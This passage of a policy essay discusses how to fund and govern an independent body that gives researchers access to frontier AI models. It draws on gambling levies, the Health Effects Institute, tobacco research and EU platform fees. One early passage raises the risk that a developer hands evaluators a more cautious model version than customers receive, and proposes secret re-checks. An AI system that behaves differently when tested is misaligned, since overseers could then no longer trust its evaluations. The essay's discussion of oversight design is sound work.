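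The fee would have to cover computing as well as staff. In Gujarat, the market price of an audit was far below the cost of doing one, an early sign that auditors were making up results. An intermediary could likewise estimate what a thorough test should cost and investigate any evaluator that spent much less.

Re-checks should be easier with AI models than with factories, because a factory's pollution changes from day to day, while a developer can preserve an exact version of a model. The developer would have to keep that version available, and the team doing the re-check would need to repeat queries enough times to allow for random variation in the model's replies. If one round of tests cost $500,000, having another team repeat a fifth of it would add about $100,000.

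Some re-checks should also be secret. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. A developer could similarly give known evaluators a more cautious version of a model than its customers get. The intermediary could repeat a sample of tests through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results, but this would work only for models already on sale.

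An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy in AI testing. The engineers could measure a plant's pollution fairly reliably, but a second AI team might find a dangerous ability that the first missed simply because it was better at drawing it out. If pay depended on matching the other team, both would have a reason to use the same conventional methods. A bonus would suit only tests with clear, repeatable scores. For other tests, the intermediary could publish the differences between the teams' results and ask the teams to explain them.

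Outside researchers usually bring their own questions, and many of these apply to several developers' models. A researcher studying how safety filters fail, for example, could submit one plan, and the intermediary could draw the model at random while leaving the topic to the researcher. The researcher could not pick a developer that might later offer a job, and a developer could not invite only sympathetic researchers. Studies that needed one particular model would go through the ordinary selection process.

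Developers' credits would need the same treatment as their cash. A developer that approved credits for each project would in effect be choosing and paying its own examiner, even if a levy covered the researcher's salary. Developers could instead give the intermediary a fixed amount of computing each year, which it would divide among approved projects without telling developers in advance which projects would receive it.

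Better reports may not change how developers behave unless someone acts on them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, a power an access intermediary would not have. The intermediary could send serious findings to the Commerce Department, which under the FRONTIER Act could order a further assessment, or to an insurer that could raise the developer's premium. Researchers would need to know before they started that their findings might be passed on, since a developer is likely to fight harder over a paper that could cost it money.

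## Can industry money pay for independent research?

For an access intermediary, a funder who pays researchers to study some questions and not others is a larger risk than an auditor who reports a false reading. Re-checks can catch the false reading but not the funder's choice of questions. The intermediary's closest precedents are schemes in which gambling, car and tobacco companies paid for research into the harm their own products do.

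### From donations to a levy on gambling

Until 2025, Britain's gambling companies decided how much to give to research and treatment. The Gambling Commission required a yearly contribution as a condition of their licences but had no legal power to set the amount. According to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), contributions varied widely and many operators did not pay their fair share. Four companies supplied the vast majority of the donations. The main recipient, the charity GambleAware, received about £47 million in 2022–23 and spent about £9 million on research.

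The department also reported a perception that the industry improperly influenced how the money was used. That is weaker than evidence that a company altered a study, but the distrust itself did harm. In Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025), John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, said that very good colleagues avoided the subject because of the risk to their reputations. DCMS found that a small number of researchers produced most of the British studies.

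Since April 2025, every licensed operator has had to pay a percentage of its gross gambling yield, the money customers stake minus the winnings it pays out. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists the main rates:

| Type of operator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online operators and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and on-course bookmakers | 0.2% |
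| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and machine technical licences | 0.1% |

The levy rates reflect each kind of gambling's association with harm and its fixed costs. An online company with a yield of £200 million owes £2.2 million, while a chain of betting shops with the same yield owes £1 million. A minister told the House of Lords that an operator that does not pay risks losing its licence (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

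Small firms objected to the final terms. Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators* reports that the government first proposed a £500,000 yield threshold, then replaced it with an exemption for bills of £10 or less. A bookmaker with a yield of £400,000 therefore owes £2,000 instead of nothing.

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, well above the £90 million to £100 million that DCMS had expected. Half goes to treatment, through NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments. Prevention gets 30%, through a public health office in England and the same two governments. The other 20% pays for research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency. The Gambling Commission keeps a small part of the research money, and its levy-funded research budget is £2.8 million for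 2026–27.

The UK government says gambling companies have "no say" over how the levy is spent, but its *Gambling Levy Programme Board* explains that the culture secretary and the Treasury must consent to the spending. Parliament set the rates in regulations that do not mention the 20/30/50 split, so a later government could probably move money from research to treatment without going back to Parliament. A levy for AI research could avoid this weakness by putting the research share in the law itself.

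### Complaints from both directions

In June 2025 UKRI invited bids to run a £10 million research centre on gambling harms, and campaigners attacked the invitation within weeks. Will Prochaska, director of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, told Times Higher Education that the research themes and the first conflict-of-interest policy "could have been written by the gambling industry". He said companies had always been comfortable with studies of why certain individuals become addicted, but much less comfortable with studies of advertising and addictive products. UKRI revised the details of the invitation seven times in under two months.

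The current invitation includes themes that companies might dislike, such as operators' practices, product design and targeted advertising, alongside individual risk factors. Campaigners could press for changes only because UKRI published its themes before spending any money. If a charity's staff had quietly rejected proposals about advertising, campaigners would have had no public decision to protest against.

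Some academics wanted stricter limits on who could apply. Under one proposal, anyone whom GambleAware or a similar body had funded could not have applied for at least three years. McAlaney replied that this would exclude nearly every established gambling researcher in Britain. The blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2025) complained that campaigners wanted to remove experienced academics so that activists could use the levy to justify bans they had already decided on. A new AI fund would face a similar choice about whether to fund researchers with past ties to developers.

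UKRI requires researchers to disclose past industry funding but does not exclude them for it. On its declaration form, UKRI asks them how they will keep their work free from undue influence and requires them to report new interests promptly (UKRI (2026)). It is stricter about current ties. Levy payers cannot receive grants, and UKRI does not expect researchers to hold levy payer and programme funding at the same time.

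The centre opened in May 2026, led by the universities of Glasgow, Sheffield and Swansea, and King's College London. UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* also lists 19 research partnerships, 32 rapid evidence reviews and four policy fellows. It puts the research share for 2025–26 at £22.1 million, a little under a fifth of £120 million but about two and a half times what GambleAware spent on research in 2022–23. A further £18 million call for grants closes on 8 December, according to UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants*. So the levy has already funded more research, but it will take years to find out whether that research differs from what the industry's donations funded. Sorting the grants by topic would be a good early test of that.

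The changeover was harder on charities. DCMS had to set up a fund offering three months of grants from April 2026 to keep services running, as Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) reported. GamCare, the largest frontline charity, had built up a £16 million reserve for the transition, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). More than a year passed between the start of the gambling levy and the opening of UKRI's centre. AI evaluators could face a similar funding gap if foundations stopped giving when a levy became law.

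### Half from the government, half from car makers

Vehicle makers have paid for research on exhaust fumes since 1980 through the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the industry founded it together after talks about how to produce science that both could trust. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its funding from the two as typically "balanced". EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's share at $25 million for 2015–2020, or about $5 million a year. An equal amount from industry would have given the institute roughly $10 million a year, close to what a twenty-person access intermediary would need before computing costs.

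Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) help choose its board members but no one else. According to an HEI presentation to the National Academies, the EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on the board's members. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. One committee selects all the research by competition and the other reviews the finished work, so the people who judge a study are not the ones who chose it and might want it to look worthwhile. HEI publishes every result, favourable or not, with the reviewers' commentary.

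The two-committee process at the Health Effects Institute (HEI) is careful but slow. In 1986, six years after HEI's founding, the US government's audit office found that it had completed only four projects and had 49 under way (GAO's *Air Quality Standards*). Developers replace AI models within months, so an AI access intermediary with two committees would need to review some work much faster.

HEI's best-known test involved the Six Cities study, which it had not funded. Harvard researchers published the study in 1993 after following 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this result when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but Harvard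 had promised the participants confidentiality.

Harvard turned to HEI, which chose an outside team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team received the confidential records, checked them for errors, repeated the original calculations and analysed the data in many other ways. In 2000 it reported a 28% increase, close to Harvard's 26%. It also found that the risk was greater for people with less education, which the original paper had not shown. Car makers were paying about half of HEI's core budget at the time, and much of industry had fought the rules that the confirmed evidence supported.

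One good outcome doesn't prove that the rules always work, and the original result may have been too solid to overturn. But in this case HEI did the job of an access intermediary, with an advantage that an AI intermediary would lack. The confidential material belonged to a university that wanted to be vindicated, not to one of HEI's sponsors.

The government half of the money now looks less secure. HigherGov, a database of federal grants, lists an EPA award towards HEI's 2025–2030 plan, but awards can be cut short, and the EPA cancelled hundreds of other grants in 2025. That July it announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which HEI lists as a sponsor. If the agency stopped paying, HEI would have to shrink or depend mainly on industry. An AI body with the same arrangement should decide in advance which it would do. A rule that developers' money may never exceed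 half would protect its independence, but each dollar a hostile government withdrew would then also force the body to give up a dollar from developers.

### Two uses of cigarette money

In 1954 American cigarette companies promised the public impartial research on smoking and health. They set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which had a board of respected scientists to choose its grants. But the companies' lawyers also ran "special projects" that bypassed the board and often supplied evidence or expert witnesses for lawsuits. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had used the council in a decades-long fraud on the public.

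Many of the council's ordinary grants went to sound research on the biology of disease that had little to do with cigarettes. For a 1991 paper, Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists with council grants and found that most believed smoking was addictive and caused serious illness. The companies did not need these scientists to lie, because they could point to the research as a sign that the link between smoking and disease was still an open question, while paying for work that was unlikely to settle it.

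In 1988, California's voters added 25 cents to the tax on a packet of cigarettes and set aside 5% of the proceeds for research. The University of California runs the resulting Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program, and scientists from outside the state review the applications. In both cases the money came from cigarette sales, so its source cannot explain why one body became part of a fraud and the other did not. In California, the companies had no control over the grants.

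Tobacco companies still had influence over California's legislature. In the mid-1990s lawmakers diverted some of the tobacco tax money for research and education to medical care, until courts ruled against the diversion. The tax also raises less as people give up smoking.

### Biased answers and biased questions

The best measurements of how sponsors affect results come from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical studies. They used 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with others. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

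This might partly reflect companies' skill at choosing products that work. But that skill would not explain why the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. Badly run trials don't explain the bias either, because the sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most of the usual measures of quality and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). The bias may come from choices such as testing a new drug against too low a dose of an old one, or from leaving disappointing trials unpublished. A reviewer who checked only whether researchers had followed their methods would miss both problems. HEI's rule that it publishes everything deals with unpublished trials.

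The gap can be far larger when the evidence threatens an entire industry. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Authors' ties predicted a review's conclusion better than its quality did.

Bias in the choice of questions is harder to measure, because each study may be honest. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of the subject in 2018. Nineteen compared topics by source of funding and found that industry tends to favour research on things it can sell. Others used internal company documents to show how industries had steered whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions. Re-analysis could not correct this bias, because repeating a study of gamblers' personalities provides no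 evidence about the design of a betting app.

Research on technology companies shows signs of the same problem. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) found that half of the social media research in leading journals had ties to industry that authors could have disclosed, through past funding, collaboration or employment. Most of these papers did not disclose them. Research with such ties focused less on the effects of platform-wide features, which companies choose. This finding is a correlation, and companies may seek out researchers who already prefer other topics.

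*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) classified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability. It found that the leading companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, with less attention to problems that arise in use, and that there were gaps on topics such as persuasive and addictive features. The company papers were in-house work, not sponsored university research, and a developer may reasonably want to fix a model before selling it. But if developers had a say in an intermediary's agenda, their priorities would probably pull it in the same direction, and outside researchers could then contribute least on the subjects that most needed their help.

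Neither study of technology companies measured whether researchers with industry ties judge a company's products more favorably. The medical figures can't substitute for that measurement, because success is defined much more clearly in drug trials than in most research on AI models.

### When the payer also supplies the thing under study

Researchers who need a company to hand over its product are in a weaker position than those who can buy a packet of cigarettes or measure the air beside a road. Another group funded by car makers, the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector, showed this. Backed by Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler, it commissioned a test in 2014 that exposed ten monkeys to exhaust from a diesel Volkswagen. Volkswagen supplied the car, and the American scientists who ran the experiment did not know that it contained software that reduced its emissions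 in laboratory tests. They could have measured everything correctly and passed a strict peer review without learning what the same model emitted on the road.

Meta's research on the 2020 US election is closer to what an AI intermediary would do. Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected users' politics. The academics took no pay from the company, registered their plans in advance, and had the final say over what the main papers concluded. Meta's staff handled the raw data to protect users' privacy. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed as its observer, praised the quality of the work but called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics relied on Meta's staff to learn what data existed and therefore which questions they could study.

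Meta had also made temporary emergency changes to its news feed around the election, while one of the experiments was running. Other researchers later argued that the changes could have made the ordinary feed look less prone to spreading misinformation than it was. The academics had followed nearly every rule that separates better schemes from worse ones, but Meta still controlled the product they were studying. The table applies those rules to developers that both pay for research and control access to the models.

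| Rule | Where it helped or failed | If the payer also controls access |
|---|---|---|
| The law sets the payment | Gambling levy, California's tobacco tax | Secures the budget, but a developer can still refuse or delay access |
| Payers do not choose projects | HEI's committees chose freely; the tobacco companies' lawyers bypassed their board | Fails if a project needs the developer's agreement before it can get a grant |
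| Separate people choose and review studies | HEI | Works if reviewers can confirm which version of the model the researchers had |
| Every result is public | HEI | Covers finished studies, but a study that a developer blocks has no result |
| Payers receive no grants and give researchers no money | UKRI's gambling programme | Works for cash, but nearly every project still needs the payer's cooperation |

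UKRI has already faced the problem in the last row. Its gambling programme bars contact with the industry but allows exceptions, for example when researchers need a company's private data. The company may not fund or co-write the study, and the researchers must declare the contact, pass an ethics review and get approval in advance. The Gambling Commission also warns that gambling research often depends on sharing data with parties with commercial interests, and says it should not go ahead with a project if the conflict is serious enough.

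In gambling research these exceptions are meant to be rare, since a researcher can survey gamblers or study advertisements without a company's help. Almost every study of a closed AI model would need an exception. An intermediary could therefore make UKRI's conditions the standard terms for all its projects. The developer would supply access but have no part in the funding or the writing. Any free credits would go to the intermediary, not to particular researchers.

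UKRI's application process would be risky to copy. Applicants must name the data they need and, where they have already arranged access, attach a letter of support from whoever controls it. In AI, a developer would see the research plan before the funder had judged it, and could block a project it disliked by delaying the letter. An intermediary should instead judge the science first, then request access itself under an agreement that already covers a whole class of studies. Tying developers' payments to access, as some have proposed, would make such agreements easier to obtain.

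An intermediary that published every result would also have to report the studies that never happened. If it approved 40 projects and developers blocked six, it could publish the six titles, the developers' stated reasons and how long each request took. Readers could then see whether the blocked projects had a subject in common. Critics of the old gambling system lacked this kind of evidence. They suspected that donors' preferences shaped research but could not count the proposals that nobody had funded.

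The intermediary's staff might still avoid subjects that developers dislike. To limit this, it could publish its themes for comment before each round, as UKRI did. It could also reserve part of the budget, perhaps a quarter, for questions proposed by people with no stake in the industry, such as teachers, doctors or consumer groups. If a developer objected to one of these studies on security grounds, an outside reviewer would decide whether the risk was real.

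## How a charge on AI developers could be set, and whether it would be lawful

Britain's gambling levy and California's tobacco tax keep companies out of decisions about which research to fund, partly because a law fixes what each company owes. A similar law for AI would apply to far fewer companies, whose finances differ enormously. Legislators would have to decide who pays, how to divide the cost and what happens when a large payer refuses or goes to court. In the United States they would also have to satisfy constitutional rules about taxes, spending and speech.

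### Who could be charged

Frontier developers are the natural group to charge because they build the models and control access to them. But there are only a few of them, so losing one could remove a large share of the budget.

Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that many models run on, already meter every hour of use, so a charge on AI computing would be easy to collect. But the largest of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop models and own stakes in other developers, so charging cloud companies would add few new payers. They would probably pass the cost on to everyone who rents the same machines, including universities.

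Charging developers' business customers would spread the cost over many more companies. If 300,000 companies bought access to frontier models, a $60 million budget would cost each of them $200 a year, so none would gain much by lobbying against the charge. The PCAOB's accounting support fee similarly spreads that body's costs over thousands of companies. Collection would be harder, because only the developers know who their customers are. Developers would have to add the charge to their invoices and pass the money on, as airlines do with ticket taxes, and a developer that disliked the intermediary could be slow to do so.

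The researchers who use the service could pay a user fee instead. If 300 projects shared the $60 million, each would owe $200,000, which would exclude most doctoral students and many universities. A $500 application fee might discourage careless applications, but it would raise only $150,000, or 0.25% of the budget.

### What to measure

A charge on developers could be based on their revenue, profit, spending, computing use or the number of models they release. Revenue is hard to hide, but a company such as Google sells AI as part of search, office software and cloud services, so someone must decide how much of its revenue comes from the models. Profit is a better guide to what a company can afford, but several developers operate at a loss.

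A charge based on capital spending, like the 0.05% contribution to the AI Assessment Fund, misses developers that rent their computers. The FRONTIER Act has a definition that avoids this problem, though the bill uses it only to decide which companies its rules cover. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, "AI-related development expenditures" include everything a company pays for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however its accountants record the cost. Both computer rental and safety testing would count, so a charge on this base would make safety testing slightly more expensive unless legislators exempted it.

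A charge on computing would be easier to apply to rented machines than to a developer's own data centres. A developer would also pay more than a rival that built an equally capable model with half the computing.

A fee per model would work like the FDA's application fee. With 20 releases a year, the fee would be $3 million per model, but if developers released only 12, it would have to rise to $5 million or the intermediary would be short of money. The fee would also give developers a reason to describe a new model as a minor update. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" is meant to draw this line for its reporting rules. It covers changes such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. Developers would dispute that definition more often if it decided whether they owed millions of dollars.

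A revenue threshold can also make the charge jump sharply. If a charge of 0.06% of revenue applied to companies earning more than $500 million, the threshold in New York's AI law, a developer with $499 million would owe nothing, while one with $501 million would owe $300,600. If the charge applied only to revenue above the threshold, the second developer would owe $600. The FRONTIER Act's threshold has a different problem. A company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so a developer that spent billions before selling anything would fall outside it, even if its unreleased models were the ones researchers most needed to study.

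### A $60 million budget and five developers

Suppose an access intermediary needs $60 million a year, enough for a large staff and a great deal of computing, and five developers must cover it. The developers' finances below are invented, but the mix of large profits and large losses is realistic.

| Developer | Revenue | Profit or loss | Owes on a revenue base | Owes on a profit base | Owes as a flat fee |
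|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $10 billion profit | $24 million | $50 million | $12 million |
| B | $30 billion | $8 billion loss | $18 million | $0 | $12 million |
| C | $20 billion | $2 billion profit | $12 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| D | $8 billion | $2 billion loss | $4.8 million | $0 | $12 million |
| E | $2 billion | $1 billion loss | $1.2 million | $0 | $12 million |

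If the charge is based on revenue, developers split the bill in proportion to their revenue, which totals $100 billion across the group, so each pays 0.06% of its revenue. A still supplies 40% of the budget, and A and B together supply 70%.

The charge based on profit exempts three of the five developers, including the second largest, and A pays 83% of the total. It is also unstable, because if A made a loss the following year, C would owe the whole $60 million, or 3% of its profit. Under the flat fee, all five pay the same amount, which is 0.6% of E's revenue but only 0.03% of A's.

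A charge on development spending would rank the payers differently. If the five developers spent $20 billion, $25 billion, $8 billion, $5 billion and $2 billion, a rate of 0.1% would raise $60 million, and loss-making B would pay the most. This seems the fairest base for frontier AI, because it follows the activity that creates the need for outside study and applies even before that activity is profitable. However, the charge would raise less if investment in AI fell.

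It also matters whether the law fixes the total or the rate, because a fixed total protects the intermediary's budget better and gives competitors a reason to check each other's accounts. Suppose A persuades the collector that half its revenue comes from other products, so it declares $20 billion. If the law divides a fixed $60 million, A's bill falls from $24 million to $15 million and the other four owe $9 million more between them, so they would have good reason to challenge A's accounts. If the law sets a rate of 0.06%, A saves $12 million, the intermediary loses $12 million, and A's competitors lose nothing.

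### Europe's fee on large platforms

The European Union already divides a fixed total among a small group of technology companies. Under the Digital Services Act, it charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the European Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the services, mainly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, or of its corporate group's if it belongs to one. If the cap reduces one company's bill, those still below their caps cover the difference.

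A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing. *Meta files legal complaint about platform supervisory fee under DSA* (Euronews, 2024) reports a Meta spokesperson's complaint that this left other companies with a disproportionate share, even when the exempt company had many users or needed more supervision. Meta has an interest in the argument, but it describes the formula correctly. The Commission's reason for exempting loss-making companies is that a fee should not threaten a company's survival.

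The same cap would leave the intermediary in the example $54 million short of the $60 million it needs. A could owe no more than $5 million and C no more than $1 million, and the other three would owe nothing. Raising the full $60 million under this cap would take combined profits of $120 billion. If A belonged to a corporate group that earned $100 billion, its limit would rise to $50 million, but the intermediary would still be $9 million short, and A would be supplying 98% of the money raised. The cap works for the EU because the companies it charges include some of the most profitable in the world.

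Even so, one company pays a large share of the fees. Meta put its 2024 fee at €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision* (Bertuzzi, 2025) gives total fees of €45 million for 2024 and €58 million for 2025. Meta's share was about 24% if its figure belongs to the 2024 total and 19% if it belongs to the 2025 total.

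The fee will soon apply to a frontier developer's main product. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, with compliance due by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). OpenAI would probably become liable for the fee in 2027. If it reported a loss for the previous year, it would owe nothing, although the Commission would still have to supervise ChatGPT.

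### What Meta and TikTok won

Both companies sued over their fees for 2023. The Commission had doubted that the platforms were all counting users in the same way, and some had claimed confidentiality for their figures. It therefore estimated user numbers itself with data from two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached an explanation of the method to each company's bill.

On 10 September 2025 the General Court of the European Union, in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), accepted that using one method for all platforms was lawful and sensible, since each platform's fee depends on how it compares with the others. But it held that the Commission should have set out a method this important in a delegated act, a type of regulation on which the Commission must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the member states can object.

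The court annulled the bills but did not release the companies from paying. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the rulings, the judges found no error in the obligation itself. They kept the bills in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly and issue new bills.

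That repair looks simple, since the Commission could add the method to its existing fee regulation, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Instead, the Commission filed an appeal in the Meta case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, so the 12 months have not begun. In August 2026, Brandstätter reported in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that the lack of a clear counting method was still causing uncertainty, including for smaller services that might cross the 45 million threshold.

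An AI levy could run into the same difficulty over how revenue or development spending is defined. Legislators should put the definition, and the collector's power to make its own estimate, in the law itself or in a regulation adopted through the full procedure. User numbers would be a poor base for an AI levy because a business can serve a million people through a single API account.

### A cap, a reserve and payment in advance

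A different cap would limit each payer's share of the budget. If no developer in the example could pay more than 25%, or $15 million, A and B would both reach the cap on the revenue base. If the others had to make up the difference, C would reach it too, and D and E would owe $12 million and $3 million. D and E would then be paying 0.15% of their revenue, four times A's rate. With five payers, a 20% cap would make everyone pay the same amount, and a lower cap could not raise the full budget.

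The cap works better if the other developers don't make up the difference. A and B would pay $15 million each, and C, D and E would pay their original shares, for a total of $48 million. Taxpayers or foundations would have to supply the remaining $12 million. This gives the intermediary a second source of money, but a fifth of its budget would then depend on yearly political decisions or foundations' changing priorities, which a levy is supposed to avoid.

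A reserve would help if a payer went bankrupt, left the market or won a refund in court. A reserve of $30 million, half a year's budget, would replace A's $24 million a year for 15 months. Adding 10% to every payer's bill would build it in five years. The intermediary would have little protection at first, so a government or foundation might need to lend it the money.

The EU does not let its fee build up a reserve in this way. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) states that the work the Commission charged for in 2025 cost €42.6 million, less than the estimated €58.2 million, partly because the Commission hired staff later than planned. It will deduct the €15.7 million surplus from the costs it charges for 2027. That is fair to the payers, but an intermediary run on the same terms would begin every year without a reserve.

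Payment in advance has worked well in Europe. The Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025 for its work in 2026, and every company paid by the 31 December deadline. Eleven court cases about the fees were still open when the Commission finished its report, including challenges by Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando. Because the companies had already paid, the supervisors could keep working during the litigation.

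If a court ordered a refund, the intermediary would need the reserve to pay it. The law could instead let a court correct an overpayment by reducing the developer's bill the next year. The intermediary would then have time to plan, and a developer could not use a lawsuit to stop research already under way.

### Paying in credits

Developers would probably ask to pay part of their bill in model access or computing credits. If credits counted at list price, A could settle its $24 million bill entirely in credits. If the computing behind them cost A a quarter of that price, A would spend $6 million. The intermediary would hold $24 million of one company's credits, which it could not use to pay staff or test a competitor's model. A could reduce its real cost further by raising its list price.

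The simplest rule is that credits never reduce the charge. Developers would provide access in addition to paying it, under terms that also set how much computing each approved project could use. If legislators wanted to accept some credits as payment, they could value them at the developer's cost and limit them to perhaps a tenth of what it owes.

Requiring developers to give credits might also raise a constitutional problem in the United States. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owed raisin growers compensation when it required them to set aside part of their crop. A court might well treat computing time differently and see free access for safety research as an ordinary condition of doing business. Still, charging developers money, with the option to give credits instead, would avoid the question.

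### Charges already in law or in bills

| Charge | Who pays | What limits the amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act fee | Very large platforms and search engines | Estimated supervision costs, and 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income | Supervising those services |
| UK online safety fees | Online services with at least £250 million in qualifying worldwide revenue | The regulator's costs | Regulating online safety |
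| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The cost of administering the act | A state AI office |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | Large frontier developers | The cost of registration | A register of developers |
| California's AB 1405 (a bill as of March 2026) | AI auditors | The reasonable cost of administering the scheme | Enrolling auditors and handling complaints |
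| Mistral's proposal | Commercial AI providers active in Europe | A percentage of revenue | Culture and new content |

The European fee comes closest to what an access intermediary would need. Most of it pays for staff and supervision, but it also pays for technical support for the portal through which researchers request data from platforms. The Commission's report gives no separate cost for the portal. Still, the EU already makes technology companies help pay for a system that gives outsiders access to their data. Reuters' *No plans to get Big Tech to pay digital law compliance costs* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, ruled out a similar fee for enforcing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Germany and some members of the European Parliament had asked for one.

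Britain's fee is based on revenue, so a loss-making company can owe it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, exempts services that earn less than £10 million in the UK. It counts only revenue from the regulated parts of a service, so a retailer with a small discussion forum doesn't pay on everything it sells. An AI levy would need a similar rule for companies such as Google, and would face the same arguments about where one product ends and another begins.

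New York's charge covers only the cost of its new office, so it would pay for outside research only if the legislature added research to the office's duties.

The FRONTIER Act's registration fee has the same limit but a stronger means of enforcement. A developer that had not paid could not lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and it would owe a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is ample to enforce a small registration fee. If Congress used the fee as a research levy, the penalty would be much less than A's $24 million bill, so enforcement would depend mainly on the ban on operating.

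The bill could also undo the state charges. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that states could not impose new obligations on developers for transparency, auditing or incident reporting on catastrophic risks, and names New York's law as a target. If New York's office lost those duties, it would have few costs left to charge for. A state levy for research on privacy or political persuasion would be more likely to survive, because the ban covers only catastrophic risks. The bill is pending in a House committee, according to *US HB9925* in the bill-tracking database LegiScan.

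California's AB 1405 would charge AI auditors, not the companies they audit. In the copy that AGORA published as *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), the fees would go into a special fund reserved for the scheme, but the state could spend them only after the legislature appropriated the money. The FDA's programme fees have the same weakness.

The cultural levy that Mistral's chief executive proposed would reach much further. It would apply to every commercial provider that markets or operates AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Because the charge would depend on where customers are, developers could not avoid it by moving their headquarters. A 1% levy on $6 billion of European sales would raise $60 million. Developers would be less likely to support a research levy, because it would not offer them the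 legal protection in Mistral's plan.

### Fee or tax, and who sets the amount

American courts distinguish between a fee, which pays for something the payer receives or for the cost of regulating it, and a tax, which raises money for the public. The distinction matters most when an agency sets a charge without a specific law authorizing it. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court read the general law on agency fees narrowly, requiring a fee to reflect the value of the service to the person paying. Outside research mainly benefits the public, and a developer might not want it at all. The Commerce Department therefore probably could not create a research levy on its own.

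Congress has much more freedom. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the court upheld a law that made pipeline companies pay for the government's pipeline safety programmes, and held that it was valid whether the charge was a fee or a tax. The Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives, but the court has held that a bill that sets a charge to support a particular programme does not usually count as one. Starting the bill in the House would remove any doubt.

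State legislatures face tighter limits. In California, a state tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the constitution treats almost any charge as a tax unless it fits one of several exceptions, such as the reasonable cost of regulation. AB 1405 stays within that exception by limiting the fee to reasonable costs, but a levy for university research probably would not qualify. A state can also tax only its fair share of a business that operates across the country. A New York charge would be legally safer if it were based on sales to New Yorkers rather than on a developer's worldwide revenue.

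The next risk is that Congress delegates too much of its power. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies must pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter. A private nonprofit company, whose board includes people from the industry, estimates how much the fund will need.

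The challengers argued that Congress had let an agency, and in practice a private company, decide the size of a tax. The court upheld the fund by six votes to three. It held that the law required the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for defined purposes, neither too little nor too much, and that the law did not need to state a maximum figure. It also held that the private company could calculate and advise because the FCC made the final decision. The dissenters thought that Congress, by setting no fixed limit on the tax, had given away a power that only it may use.

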